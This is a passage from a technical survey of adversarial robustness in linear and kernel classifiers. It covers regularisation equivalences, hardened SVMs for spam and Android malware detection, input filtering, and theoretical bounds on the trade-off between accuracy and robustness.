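The last term is the penalty from ridge regression, a standard method that adds the squared length of the weights to the loss. The middle term also penalises large weights, but its strength depends on the model's current errors. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses training on inputs drawn from a single Gaussian distribution. There, the error behaves, up to constant factors, like that of ridge regression with a learning rate and penalty that adjust during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression, so in this setting a well-chosen ordinary ridge penalty would give the same model. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) treats the link with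 ridge regression as well established and extends the theory of linear models to kernel methods.

### Ordinary penalties already give some protection

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a closer equivalence for the SVM. An SVM minimises a penalty on the weights plus the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a score of at least 1. Suppose an adversary can perturb all m training examples, but the sizes of the perturbations must add up to no more than c. If no plane separates the training data, the largest total loss the adversary can cause is

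c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

This is the loss of an SVM with a penalty on the dual norm of its weights. The proof has two steps:

1. Moving an example by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖*, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖*.
2. Since the data are not separable, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is already rising, so an adversary who spends the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖*.

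If the data are separable, the adversary may have to use part of the budget before the loss rises, so the penalty is only an upper bound on the increase. The standard SVM penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, which gives the same solutions as penalising the norm itself once the coefficient is adjusted.

This result is weaker than it first appears because all the training examples share one perturbation budget. With 1,000 examples and c = 10, the average perturbation is at most 0.01, but a spammer can alter every message by the full amount, regardless of changes to the others. If each example has its own budget ε, the loss becomes Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*), with the norm inside the maximum as in adversarial logistic regression. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative because they can lead to a penalty m times as large. That is reasonable for random noise, which rarely changes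 every example in the most damaging way at once, but an attacker can make such changes.

The equivalence also helps to explain why rescaling pixels made an SVM more vulnerable in Tanay and Griffin's experiment. Penalising the weights after rescaling amounts to assuming that the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to how much it normally varies. The penalty is then very small for large weights on pixels that hardly vary, and an attacker who changes those pixels more than assumed can exploit them.

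### The penalty has to match the attack

The defender should penalise the dual of the norm that limits the attacker's changes to the input. For an ℓ1 limit, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞, and penalising it spreads the weights evenly. For an ℓ∞ limit, it is ‖w‖₁, and penalising it sets many weights to zero. For an ℓ2 limit, the ordinary SVM penalty is the right one.

The two remedies can work against each other. Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, while another puts 0.1 on each of 100 features. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1. For an input with a score of 1, the distance to the first classifier's boundary is 1 in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The distance to the second classifier's boundary is 10 in the ℓ1 norm but 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

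*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested the matching rule on a spam filter with 200 word features and a malicious-PDF detector with 114 keyword counts. In both tasks the attacker tried to change as few features as possible, and the SVM with the ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. This SVM was also among the safer classifiers against ℓ1 attacks that altered a handwritten 9 to pass as an 8, while the ordinary SVM did better against ℓ2 attacks. The handwriting comparison agrees with the theory, but it shows only one digit.

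Evenly distributed weights require the classifier to compute and store almost every feature. Demontis and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties, which gave much sparser weights and still offered reasonable security.

### Even weights against Android malware

In a larger test from the same research group, *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) hardened Drebin, a malware detector light enough to run on an Android phone. Drebin records whether an app contains particular permissions, system calls, web addresses and similar items, and a linear SVM scores the list. The researchers ruled out non-linear classifiers for this task because they would need too much computation.

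Sec-SVM uses the ordinary SVM loss but keeps each weight between a lower and an upper bound. The researchers chose the bounds by cross-validation, using a measure that combined normal detection with detection under simulated attack. The data consisted of 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, trained on 30,000 apps at a time and averaged the results over ten runs.

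In the strongest attack, the attacker knew all the weights and worked through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adding items that made an app look harmless and removing items that made it look malicious. The attacker never removed anything from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because that could break the app. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless apps, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60 per cent after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall that far. The largest weight averaged 0.5 in Sec-SVM and about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, so each change could shift Sec-SVM's score much less.

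The researchers say that hardening the classifier only slightly reduces detection when there is no attack. The best detector on clean data, an average of many linear SVMs, found over 96 per cent of malware at the same threshold, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM both found slightly less. A Sec-SVM restricted to manifest features, which the attacker couldn't remove, did considerably worse on clean data.

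Fifteen changes is still few out of 10,000 features, and Demontis and colleagues accept that detection under well-informed attacks may be unsatisfactory. But changing a working app is harder than changing a list of numbers. The attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features, which may mean encrypting or rewriting code the app needs, whereas the attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added them. With enough changes, an attacker could still make the feature lists of malicious apps almost identical to those of harmless ones.

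### Filtering the input first

Another approach filters the input before it reaches the linear classifier, without changing the penalty. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, rewrite each image as a sum of wavelets, patterns most of which cover only part of the image. An image with N pixels has N wavelet coefficients, but a few usually contain most of the information. The filter keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, which removes most of a perturbation an attacker has spread thinly over the whole image.

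Their analysis makes three main assumptions:

- K coefficients describe the clean image exactly, so that filtering doesn't damage it.
- The smallest of these coefficients is large enough, compared with ε, that the attack can't change which ones the filter keeps.
- The classifier's weights are random and independent, with positive and negative values equally likely.

Under these assumptions, the filter reduces the effect of an attack to about K/N of its original size if the attacker does not know about the filter. If the attacker does know, the reduction is smaller by a factor that grows only slowly with N, provided each wavelet covers a small enough area.

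In the experiment, a linear SVM distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with pixel values between −1 and 1. The attack budget was 0.25, an eighth of that range. Without the filter, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.20 per cent to zero. With a filter that kept 2 per cent of the coefficients, about 16 out of 784, accuracy was 98.59 per cent on clean images. Accuracy fell to 97.31 per cent when the attacker ignored the filter and to 94.62 per cent when the attacker accounted for it.

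The last figure may be too optimistic. The attack assumed that the filter would keep the same coefficients, although the condition that guarantees this held only approximately. When the filter kept more coefficients, the attack that accounted for the filter did less damage than the one that ignored it. Marzi and colleagues explain that the first attack was then targeting the wrong coefficients, and say that better iterative attacks would be easy to design. They reported none because they considered filters that keep more coefficients too weak to be useful. A stronger attack might also do more damage at 2 per cent, by deliberately changing which coefficients the filter keeps.

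The filter also makes the complete system non-linear, because the coefficients it keeps depend on the input. With two features, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, the linear boundary is the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 1. If a filter keeps only the feature with the larger absolute value, the boundary gets a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The experiment is therefore evidence that a non-linear step that takes little computation can help a linear classifier, but it does not show that a purely linear classifier can reach 94.62 per cent.

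### The boundary stays flat

Penalties, limits on the weights and adversarial training can turn or shift the plane, but not bend it. If the disc and the ring from the first section contain the same number of examples, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero, with or without these measures. A non-zero weight improves the fit on one side of the ring but worsens it by at least as much on the other.

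Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even when a plane separates the classes, a linear model can't be constant around each training input and still give different inputs different scores. After hardening, an attacker needs a larger perturbation but can calculate and reuse it as easily as before. The data also limit how large that perturbation can become, because they set an upper limit on the robustness of any accurate linear classifier. The next section derives this limit.

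## What can a curved boundary do that a straight one cannot?

A flat boundary depends on a weighted sum of the features, while a curved one can also depend on how features combine, such as whether two neighbouring pixels are both bright. On some tasks, these combinations distinguish the classes much more reliably than any weighted sum. Researchers have proved that accurate linear classifiers cannot be robust on such tasks, although some non-linear ones are. But the proofs concern the best possible classifier of each kind, and a trained classifier can be much less robust than that.

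### Constant scores

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so it can't stay constant around each training example and still give different examples different scores. If two examples are a distance D apart and have scores of −1 and 1, a perturbation of length t can move either score by at least 2t/D. A non-linear score could stay constant around each example and change only between them.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist attack, whereas linear models can't. They rely on the universal approximation theorem, under which a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer has enough units. They add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function.

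This argument is about the model's scores, but robustness depends on whether a perturbation changes the label. With only two examples, a distance D apart, a plane halfway between them is D/2 from each, and no boundary of any shape can be further from both. The sloping score makes the model less confident near the boundary but no less robust. A curved boundary has an advantage only if a plane can't separate the classes without passing close to some examples, as with the disc and the ring.

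### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, built a task of this kind from simple images. Each image contains one bright line, which the classifier must label as vertical or horizontal. The vertical images are also slightly brighter overall, because the researchers added a small number a to every pixel in them and subtracted it from every pixel in the horizontal ones.

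With 2 × 2 pixels, d = 4 and there are four images. Let x₁ and x₂ be the top and bottom pixels of the left column, and x₃ and x₄ those of the right column. For a = 0.05, a vertical line on the left is (1.05, 1.05, 0.05, 0.05) and a horizontal line at the top is (0.95, −0.05, 0.95, −0.05).

A linear classifier can separate the classes by total brightness, with the score

f_lin(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1.

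Vertical images score 0.1 and horizontal ones −0.1, so the classifier makes no errors on clean images. The weight vector has length 1, so every image is 0.1 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance. To reach it, an attacker only has to darken each pixel of a vertical image by 0.05, which a person would hardly notice. For larger images, the distance is √d·a.

A quadratic classifier can use the orientation of the line instead:

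f_quad(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄.

This score adds the products of pixels in the same column and subtracts the products of pixels in the same row. It is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. Brightness has no effect because the score factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), and adding the same amount to every pixel leaves both differences unchanged.

The label changes where x₁ = x₄ or x₂ = x₃. The pixels in each of these pairs differ by 1 in all four images, and the smallest change that makes them equal moves each by 0.5. This perturbation has length 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is seven times as long as the one that fools the linear classifier. In ℓ∞ it is ten times as large, 0.5 compared with 0.05. The attack turns the vertical line above into (1.05, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05), which is no more vertical than horizontal, so the attacker has to remove the feature that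 a person would use in order to fool this classifier.

The quadratic boundary here consists of two crossing planes, so it is not really curved. Its advantage comes from combining pixels, which a single plane can't do. When a = 0, the average vertical and horizontal images are identical, and no linear classifier can separate the classes at all.

### The ceiling for linear classifiers

No other linear classifier does better on this task without making errors. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that a linear classifier labels every input correctly. The distance formula then gives y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂ for an input with label y. Averaging over both classes cancels b and gives

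ρ = w·(m₁ − m₋₁) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖₂,

where m₁ and m₋₁ are the class averages. The two sides are equal when w points along the line between the averages, as in the nearest-centroid classifier. Otherwise the robustness is lower by a factor of cos θ, where θ is the tilt that Tanay and Griffin measured. In the 2 × 2 task, the averages differ by 0.1 in each of the four pixels. They are therefore 0.2 apart, which gives a ceiling of 0.1, and f_lin reaches it.

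Fawzi and colleagues proved a more general bound that allows for errors and unequal classes:

ρ ≤ ‖p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁‖₂ + M(|p₁ − p₋₁| + 4R).

Here p₁ and p₋₁ are the proportions of the two classes, M is the largest possible length of an input and R is the clean error. The ceiling rises with R because ρ measures how far an input must move before the classifier changes its label, even if that label is already wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in this sense, even though it can't distinguish the two classes.

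A linear classifier therefore can't be both accurate and robust if the class averages are close together. This is often the case in image recognition, because objects appear in many positions and averaging blurs the differences between them. The bound holds for every training method, including the hardening methods in the last section. However, it applies to the features the classifier receives, so if another program first computes those features from an image, the bound doesn't translate easily into a distance between images.

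### The ceiling for quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier of the form f(x) = xᵀAx computes a weighted sum of the products of pairs of features. Its average score for a class depends on the averages of these products, which are the entries of the class's second-moment matrix C. In the 2 × 2 task with a = 0, every pixel averages 0.5 in both classes. But the average of x₁x₂ is 0.5 for vertical images and 0 for horizontal ones, so C differs between the classes.

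Fawzi and colleagues' bound for these classifiers is

ρ ≤ 2√(K·N(p₁C₁ − p₋₁C₋₁) + 2KM²R).

N is the nuclear norm, which measures the size of a matrix by the sum of its singular values. The classifier's steepest upward and downward curvatures can differ by at most a factor of K. (The published formula has M instead of M², which makes no difference if every input has length 1.) The square root appears because the score changes with the square of the distance moved. If the score curves down at a rate ν in some direction, an attacker can cancel a score of s by moving √(s/ν) in that direction.

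For the 2 × 2 task with a = 0.05 and K = 1, the ceiling is about 2.19, compared with 0.1 for linear classifiers. The 2.19 ceiling is too loose to be of much use. Each image is only 1.43 from the nearest image of the other class, and an error-free classifier must give the two images different labels, so its robustness cannot exceed 1.43. The ceiling is loose partly because the proof splits the average into four parts. Averaging in one step removes the factor of 2 in front of the root and lowers the ceiling to 1.10.

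A higher ceiling also doesn't show that any classifier comes near it. The preprint of the same work (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) interpreted the difference between the ceilings as suggesting that adversarial inputs are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. The published version claims only that robust classifiers may exist in flexible families, and notes that a particular quadratic classifier can be less robust than a particular linear one. For the line task, f_quad itself, not the bound, is the evidence that a robust quadratic classifier exists.

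### Random noise

Fawzi and colleagues turned the earlier comparison between attacks and random noise into a theorem. They define robustness to noise as the length at which a random perturbation changes the label with a small probability q, averaged over the inputs. For a linear classifier and any q below 1/12,

√d·ρ / √(2 ln(2/q)) ≤ ρ_noise ≤ √d·ρ / √(1 − 12q).

With q = 0.01, noise must be about 0.31√d to 1.07√d times as long as the best attack. In the line task with 50 × 50 pixels, where d = 2,500, that is at least 15 times as long.

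Only movement along the weight vector w brings an input closer to a straight boundary. In d dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, and the rest is parallel to the boundary.

The same reasoning applies approximately to a curved boundary that is nearly flat over the length of the noise, but it fails for a strongly curved one. If one class fills a ball, the boundary is equally far from the centre in every direction, so random noise is as effective at the centre as an attack of the same size.

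### Undoing the attack by rounding

Non-linearity can also help by removing small changes before they add up. In the last section's example of 100 features with values of 1 or −1, an adversarially trained linear classifier could do no better than chance. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes every shift the attacker can make, so it labels about 98 per cent of inputs correctly with or without the attack.

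*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves a general version in which each feature matches the label only 51 per cent of the time and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. With enough features, a linear classifier can have almost no clean error and withstand random noise as large as the attack. But every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 11 per cent, however many features there are, while the robust error of the classifier that rounds its inputs falls towards zero as features are added.

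Rounding also masks gradients, which can make gradient attacks fail even on a classifier that isn't robust, so the evidence for this classifier's robustness is the proof. *Feature Purification* (2020) describes a similar effect with a smoother function. In its model of the data, ℓ2 perturbations of order 1/√d defeat every linear classifier, while a function that sets weak signals to zero and passes strong ones resists much larger perturbations.

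Rounding works here because genuine features take only two values. Nakkiran's other main example shows that robustness can require far more computation than rounding. Each input contains a string of bits and one extra feature that reveals the label, but whose signal is weak enough for an attacker to erase. A linear classifier that uses the extra feature classifies every unperturbed input correctly. A robust classifier has to compute the label from the bits, and Nakkiran chose a rule for which this takes exponentially long, so a robust boundary exists but no practical classifier can compute it.

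### Five support vector machines

Fawzi and colleagues tested their theory on SVMs with a linear kernel, polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3, and RBF kernels with a width parameter σ² of 1 and 0.1. A smaller width makes the boundary more flexible. In one task, the SVMs learned to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s using 2,000 training images, each shifted at random by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically. In the other, they learned to distinguish aeroplanes from cars using 1,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

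They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 1 and measured robustness in ℓ2 on the training images. For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

| SVM kernel | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
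| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the four non-linear SVMs were two to four times as robust as the linear one, and also more accurate. They made no training errors. If the classes are equally common, the robustness of an error-free linear classifier on these images cannot exceed 0.14, so the results suggest that the non-linear SVMs were more robust than any such classifier could be. The comparison with the linear SVM is less clear, because it mislabelled 4.8 per cent of the training images. The general bound for that error rate is about 0.33, higher than any value in the table, so it doesn't rule out a linear classifier with the same error rate being as robust as the non-linear SVMs. Fawzi and colleagues also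 didn't test a linear classifier trained to resist attack.

On the photographs, flexibility added almost no robustness. The four non-linear SVMs had test errors 5 to 8 percentage points lower than the linear SVM's, but even the best could be fooled by a change equal to 15 per cent of the distance between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues suggest using more flexible classifiers or better training. They see room for improvement because the ceiling for quadratic classifiers was 0.87, far above the measured 0.03. But 0.87 is more than twice the distance between the classes, so an error-free classifier could not reach it.

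The nearest-neighbour rule gives better evidence that a more robust boundary was possible. Under this rule, an altered training image keeps its label at least until it is halfway to the nearest example of the other class, so the rule's robustness on the training images is at least 0.36 for the digits and about 0.2 for the photographs. A curved boundary at least three times as robust as the best SVM therefore existed for the photographs, but none of the SVMs produced it. These figures apply only to images the rule has stored and give no guarantee for new ones.

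### Could the attack have missed closer boundaries?

To attack an image x, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a perturbation r that minimised

c‖r‖₂ + max(0, s·f(x + r)),

where s is the sign of the original score. The first term favours short perturbations and the second favours a change of label. They looked for the largest c at which the solution still changed the label. This problem is convex for a linear classifier, and the distance formula gives the exact answer anyway. For a curved boundary, the search gives only an upper bound, as they acknowledge, so a poor search would exaggerate the advantage of the non-linear SVMs.

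The low values for photographs are conclusive, because a better attack could only lower them. The higher values for digits are less certain. Narrow RBF kernels are the most likely to have made the search return values that are too high, because their slope fades quickly with distance. With the usual formula exp(−‖x − c‖²/2σ²), a training example 0.72 away contributes 77 per cent of its maximum when σ² is 1, but only 7 per cent when σ² is 0.1. That is weak but not zero. A narrow kernel also behaves somewhat like the nearest-neighbour rule, so the measured value of 0.32 is plausible, though the experiment can't confirm it.

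The noise measurements provide a rough check on whether the attack overestimated the distance to the polynomial kernels' boundaries. For a flat boundary and 784 pixels, random noise should need to be about 12 times as long as the shortest successful attack to change the label 1 per cent of the time. The measured ratios were 12 for the linear SVM, 11 for degree 2 and 10 for degree 3. If the polynomial boundaries were nearly flat and the attack had badly overestimated the distance to them, their ratios would have been much lower. The RBF kernels can't be checked this way because Fawzi and colleagues didn't measure their robustness to noise. These classifiers often assign one class to small pockets and everything else to the other, so noise of any length may fail to change the label.

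Certificates could settle the question by giving lower bounds on robustness. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, developed a verifier for linear, polynomial and RBF kernels and certified a high percentage of MNIST test images. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, report that this verifier is often imprecise for non-linear kernels, because each approximate operation loses some accuracy.

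Their own method rewrites the SVM as a small neural network and looks for the lowest score an attacker could cause within an ℓ∞ budget. Finding that score exactly is generally too hard, so the method uses adjustable penalties in place of the equations that link the layers, which splits the problem into small, easy parts. For any choice of penalties, the result is no higher than the true minimum, so a positive result certifies the image. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, the method certified as many images as the earlier verifier when the kernel was linear and more when it was non-linear.

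An ℓ∞ certificate also covers every ℓ2 perturbation up to the same length, so this method could give lower bounds on the distances for SVMs like those in the table. But these bounds might be far below the true distances, because an ℓ∞ limit also allows perturbations that change many pixels at once and are much longer in ℓ2. Fawzi and colleagues used ℓ2, although they think ℓ∞ is probably the better measure for images that are almost entirely black and white, like the digits.

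### Depth and width

Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether flexibility helps neural networks, which their bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers don't cover. They trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They stopped training early when necessary so that each network had an error of about 35 per cent. They then divided the length of the smallest perturbation they found by the length of the image.

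Robustness rose considerably from one layer to two, but hardly at all from two to three. Even the best network could be fooled by a change of less than 3 per cent of the image's length. In a network with one hidden layer, robustness barely changed when the number of feature maps (the filtered versions of the image that the layer produces) increased from 10 to 100. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two much deeper networks trained on the large ImageNet collection, both had a robustness of only 0.3 per cent.

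These results give limited support to the idea that depth helps. The shallow networks differed in training time as well as depth, and the attack again gave only upper bounds. The ImageNet figures show that great depth isn't enough to make a network robust, but they don't show that it reduces robustness, since the images were larger and the task harder. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also cites experiments by Tabacof and a colleague in which a weak, shallow and more linear classifier was as vulnerable as a strong deep one.

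### Limits for every boundary

The linear and quadratic bounds follow from a general theorem that applies whenever the score f(x) limits the distance r(x) to the boundary, so that r(x) ≤ τ|f(x)|^γ. The exponent γ is 1 for linear classifiers and ½ for quadratic ones. Mathematicians have shown that suitable constants exist for many other functions, including the piecewise linear functions that many deep networks compute. But the theorem gives a usable upper bound only if τ and γ are known, and Fawzi and colleagues left finding them for deep networks as an open problem.

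*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the data come from a smooth generative model, which turns a list of random numbers into an image so that small changes to the numbers cause only small changes to the image. Under this assumption, the paper derives upper bounds on robustness that hold for every classifier, and proves that some perturbations fool several accurate classifiers at once. A more flexible boundary can exceed the limit on the robustness of linear classifiers, but on data of this kind it is still subject to these general bounds.

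## Is the most accurate boundary robust, and can a learning algorithm find it?

Whether the most accurate boundary is robust depends on the data. Some boundary can be both accurate and robust if there is a gap between the classes, but if the classes overlap, some tasks have no such boundary of any shape. Even when a good boundary exists, learning it can take much more data than learning one that is only accurate, and gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can produce a worse one.

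### The Bayes classifier

The Bayes classifier gives every input its more probable label. If 70 per cent of the messages with a particular set of words are spam, it labels them all as spam and gets 30 per cent of them wrong. No classifier can have a lower clean error. Building the Bayes classifier would require the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real data, so it serves only as a theoretical benchmark.

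The definition of a Bayes classifier doesn't depend on how far the boundary is from the inputs. On the disc and the ring, every circle with a radius between 1 and 3 is a Bayes classifier because no inputs fall in the gap, and this includes both the robust circle of radius 2 and the fragile one of radius 1.1. When the classes overlap and leave no gap, there is usually only one Bayes boundary, and making it more robust may reduce clean accuracy.

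### A task on which no accurate classifier is robust

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which this trade-off is severe. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but if η is 3/√d, the average of all d has the same sign as y more than 99 per cent of the time.

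With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature so that together they look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is out of reach, because changing its sign takes a perturbation of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for any budget of at least 2η, a classifier with clean error R has a robust accuracy of at most

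pR / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19R, so a classifier with 1 per cent clean error gets at most 19 per cent of attacked inputs right, and one with 4 per cent clean error gets at most 76 per cent.

The proof depends on inputs whose strong feature disagrees with their weak ones. The features disagree in only about 5 per cent of clean inputs, and there the weak features are correct. After the attack they disagree in about 95 per cent of inputs, and there the strong feature is correct. The feature values are the same in both cases, so any boundary that classifies the clean inputs correctly must misclassify the attacked ones.

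The theorem covers classifiers of every shape, although a later paper describes it as a result about linear classifiers. The Bayes classifier for this task happens to be linear, so no curved boundary can be more accurate on clean data. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training makes a linear SVM learn this classifier if η is at least 4/√d, p is at most 0.975 and data are unlimited. Under the same conditions, ordinary training gives over 99 per cent clean accuracy and less than 1 per cent robust accuracy.

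### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image recognition differs from this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets and compared it with the perturbation budgets researchers normally use.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
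|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't move images of two classes to the same point.

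Yang and colleagues then prove that this kind of separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose every possible input of one class is at least D from every possible input of another. A classifier can give each input the label of the class with the closest member. Any perturbation shorter than D/2 leaves the input closer to its own class, so the classifier makes no errors on either the original inputs or the perturbed ones. It resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, but it measures distances to all possible members of a class, including those not in the training data.

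The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that its assumption holds. In high dimensions, a finite sample can look well separated even if the classes overlap. For example, in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed task, with 10,000 weak features and 60,000 examples, every pair of examples from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞, compared with a budget of 0.06, yet no accurate classifier is robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs are too rare to appear in test sets, but this is also true of the constructed task.

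People recognise the altered images, which is a better reason to think that a robust classifier exists for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more mistakes than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because models also use fragile features that people ignore. This would explain why robust training lowers accuracy even on data that people find easy.

Trained networks do show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a curve to the size of the perturbations that fooled them. On its ℓ∞ curve, the perturbation shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 57 to 80 per cent. The comparison covers only existing architectures and training methods, so we can't infer from it whether a better method could avoid the loss.

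### Did the model fail, or did the true label change?

Robust error can include cases in which the attacker has changed an input's true class. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate these cases from genuine failures of the model. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's label but leaves the true score, which determines the true label, unchanged.

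Suppose the true boundary is a plane with weights w\* and the model has learned weights w, with both planes passing through the origin. A consistent perturbation must run parallel to the true boundary, so only the part of w at right angles to w\* helps the attacker. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, the shortest consistent ℓ2 attack on x has length

|w·x| / (‖w‖₂ sin θ).

This is the ordinary distance to the model's boundary divided by sin θ. When θ is 30 degrees, the attacker needs a perturbation twice the usual size, and if the model has learned the true direction, no consistent attack exists. A similar formula using the dual norm holds for other norms.

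The test is stricter than necessary because a perturbation can change the true score without changing the true label. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat their error rate as a lower bound on genuine failures and ordinary robust error as an upper bound.

They also worked out how training affects these errors when the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the true boundary is linear, and the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. More data reduces the error from consistent attacks faster than it reduces ordinary robust error. But if the true weights can take any value, even the best possible estimate from finite data is slightly misaligned with them, so some inputs remain open to consistent attack.

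On this definition, the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' task is inconsistent, because altering the weak features reverses which label is more probable. No consistent attack can fool a Bayes classifier, because its label depends only on the true probability. Tsipras and colleagues still count the attacked inputs as errors because they hold the original label fixed. That is the right choice for spam, since an advertisement padded with harmless words is still an advertisement, but it is less clearly right for an image that the attacker has made ambiguous.

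### How far does a robust boundary have to move?

On less extreme data, the most robust boundary may lie close to the Bayes boundary. Suppose inputs have one feature, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each of two classes. One class has mean −1 and makes up 80 per cent of inputs, and the other has mean 1 and makes up 20 per cent. The Bayes classifier puts the threshold at 0.69. For a budget of 0.1, the threshold with the lowest robust error is 0.77. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 0.77 raises clean error from 11.21 to 11.25 per cent and lowers robust error from 12.81 to 12.76 per cent.

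Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a general version for two classes, with any norm and no restriction on the shape of the classifier's regions. Within any bounded part of the input space, the regions with the lowest robust error differ from the Bayes regions by a distance of at most

- C√ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not arbitrarily sharp spikes
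- Cε if the boundary is also smooth, so that its direction changes at a limited rate.

The constant C depends on the data and the norm but not on ε. The theorem assumes that the two class densities are continuous, inputs can occur everywhere, and the densities change at a limited rate near the boundary. It also assumes that the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This rules out the disc and the ring, where the gap contains no inputs and the Bayes boundary is not unique.

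Morris and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean this geometric distance, which by itself gives little information about error rates. A boundary can be close to the Bayes boundary and still have a high robust error if many inputs lie near both. The result is most informative when there are few features, because in the smooth case C can grow in proportion to the number of features d. With a budget of order 1/√d, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, a bound of this kind would then be of order √d, which allows the boundary to move a long way.

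*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compares a classifier's robust error with the clean error of the Bayes classifier. The difference comes from extra clean errors and from inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary for an attacker to change their predicted label. The difference is at least half the sum of the two and at most the full sum.

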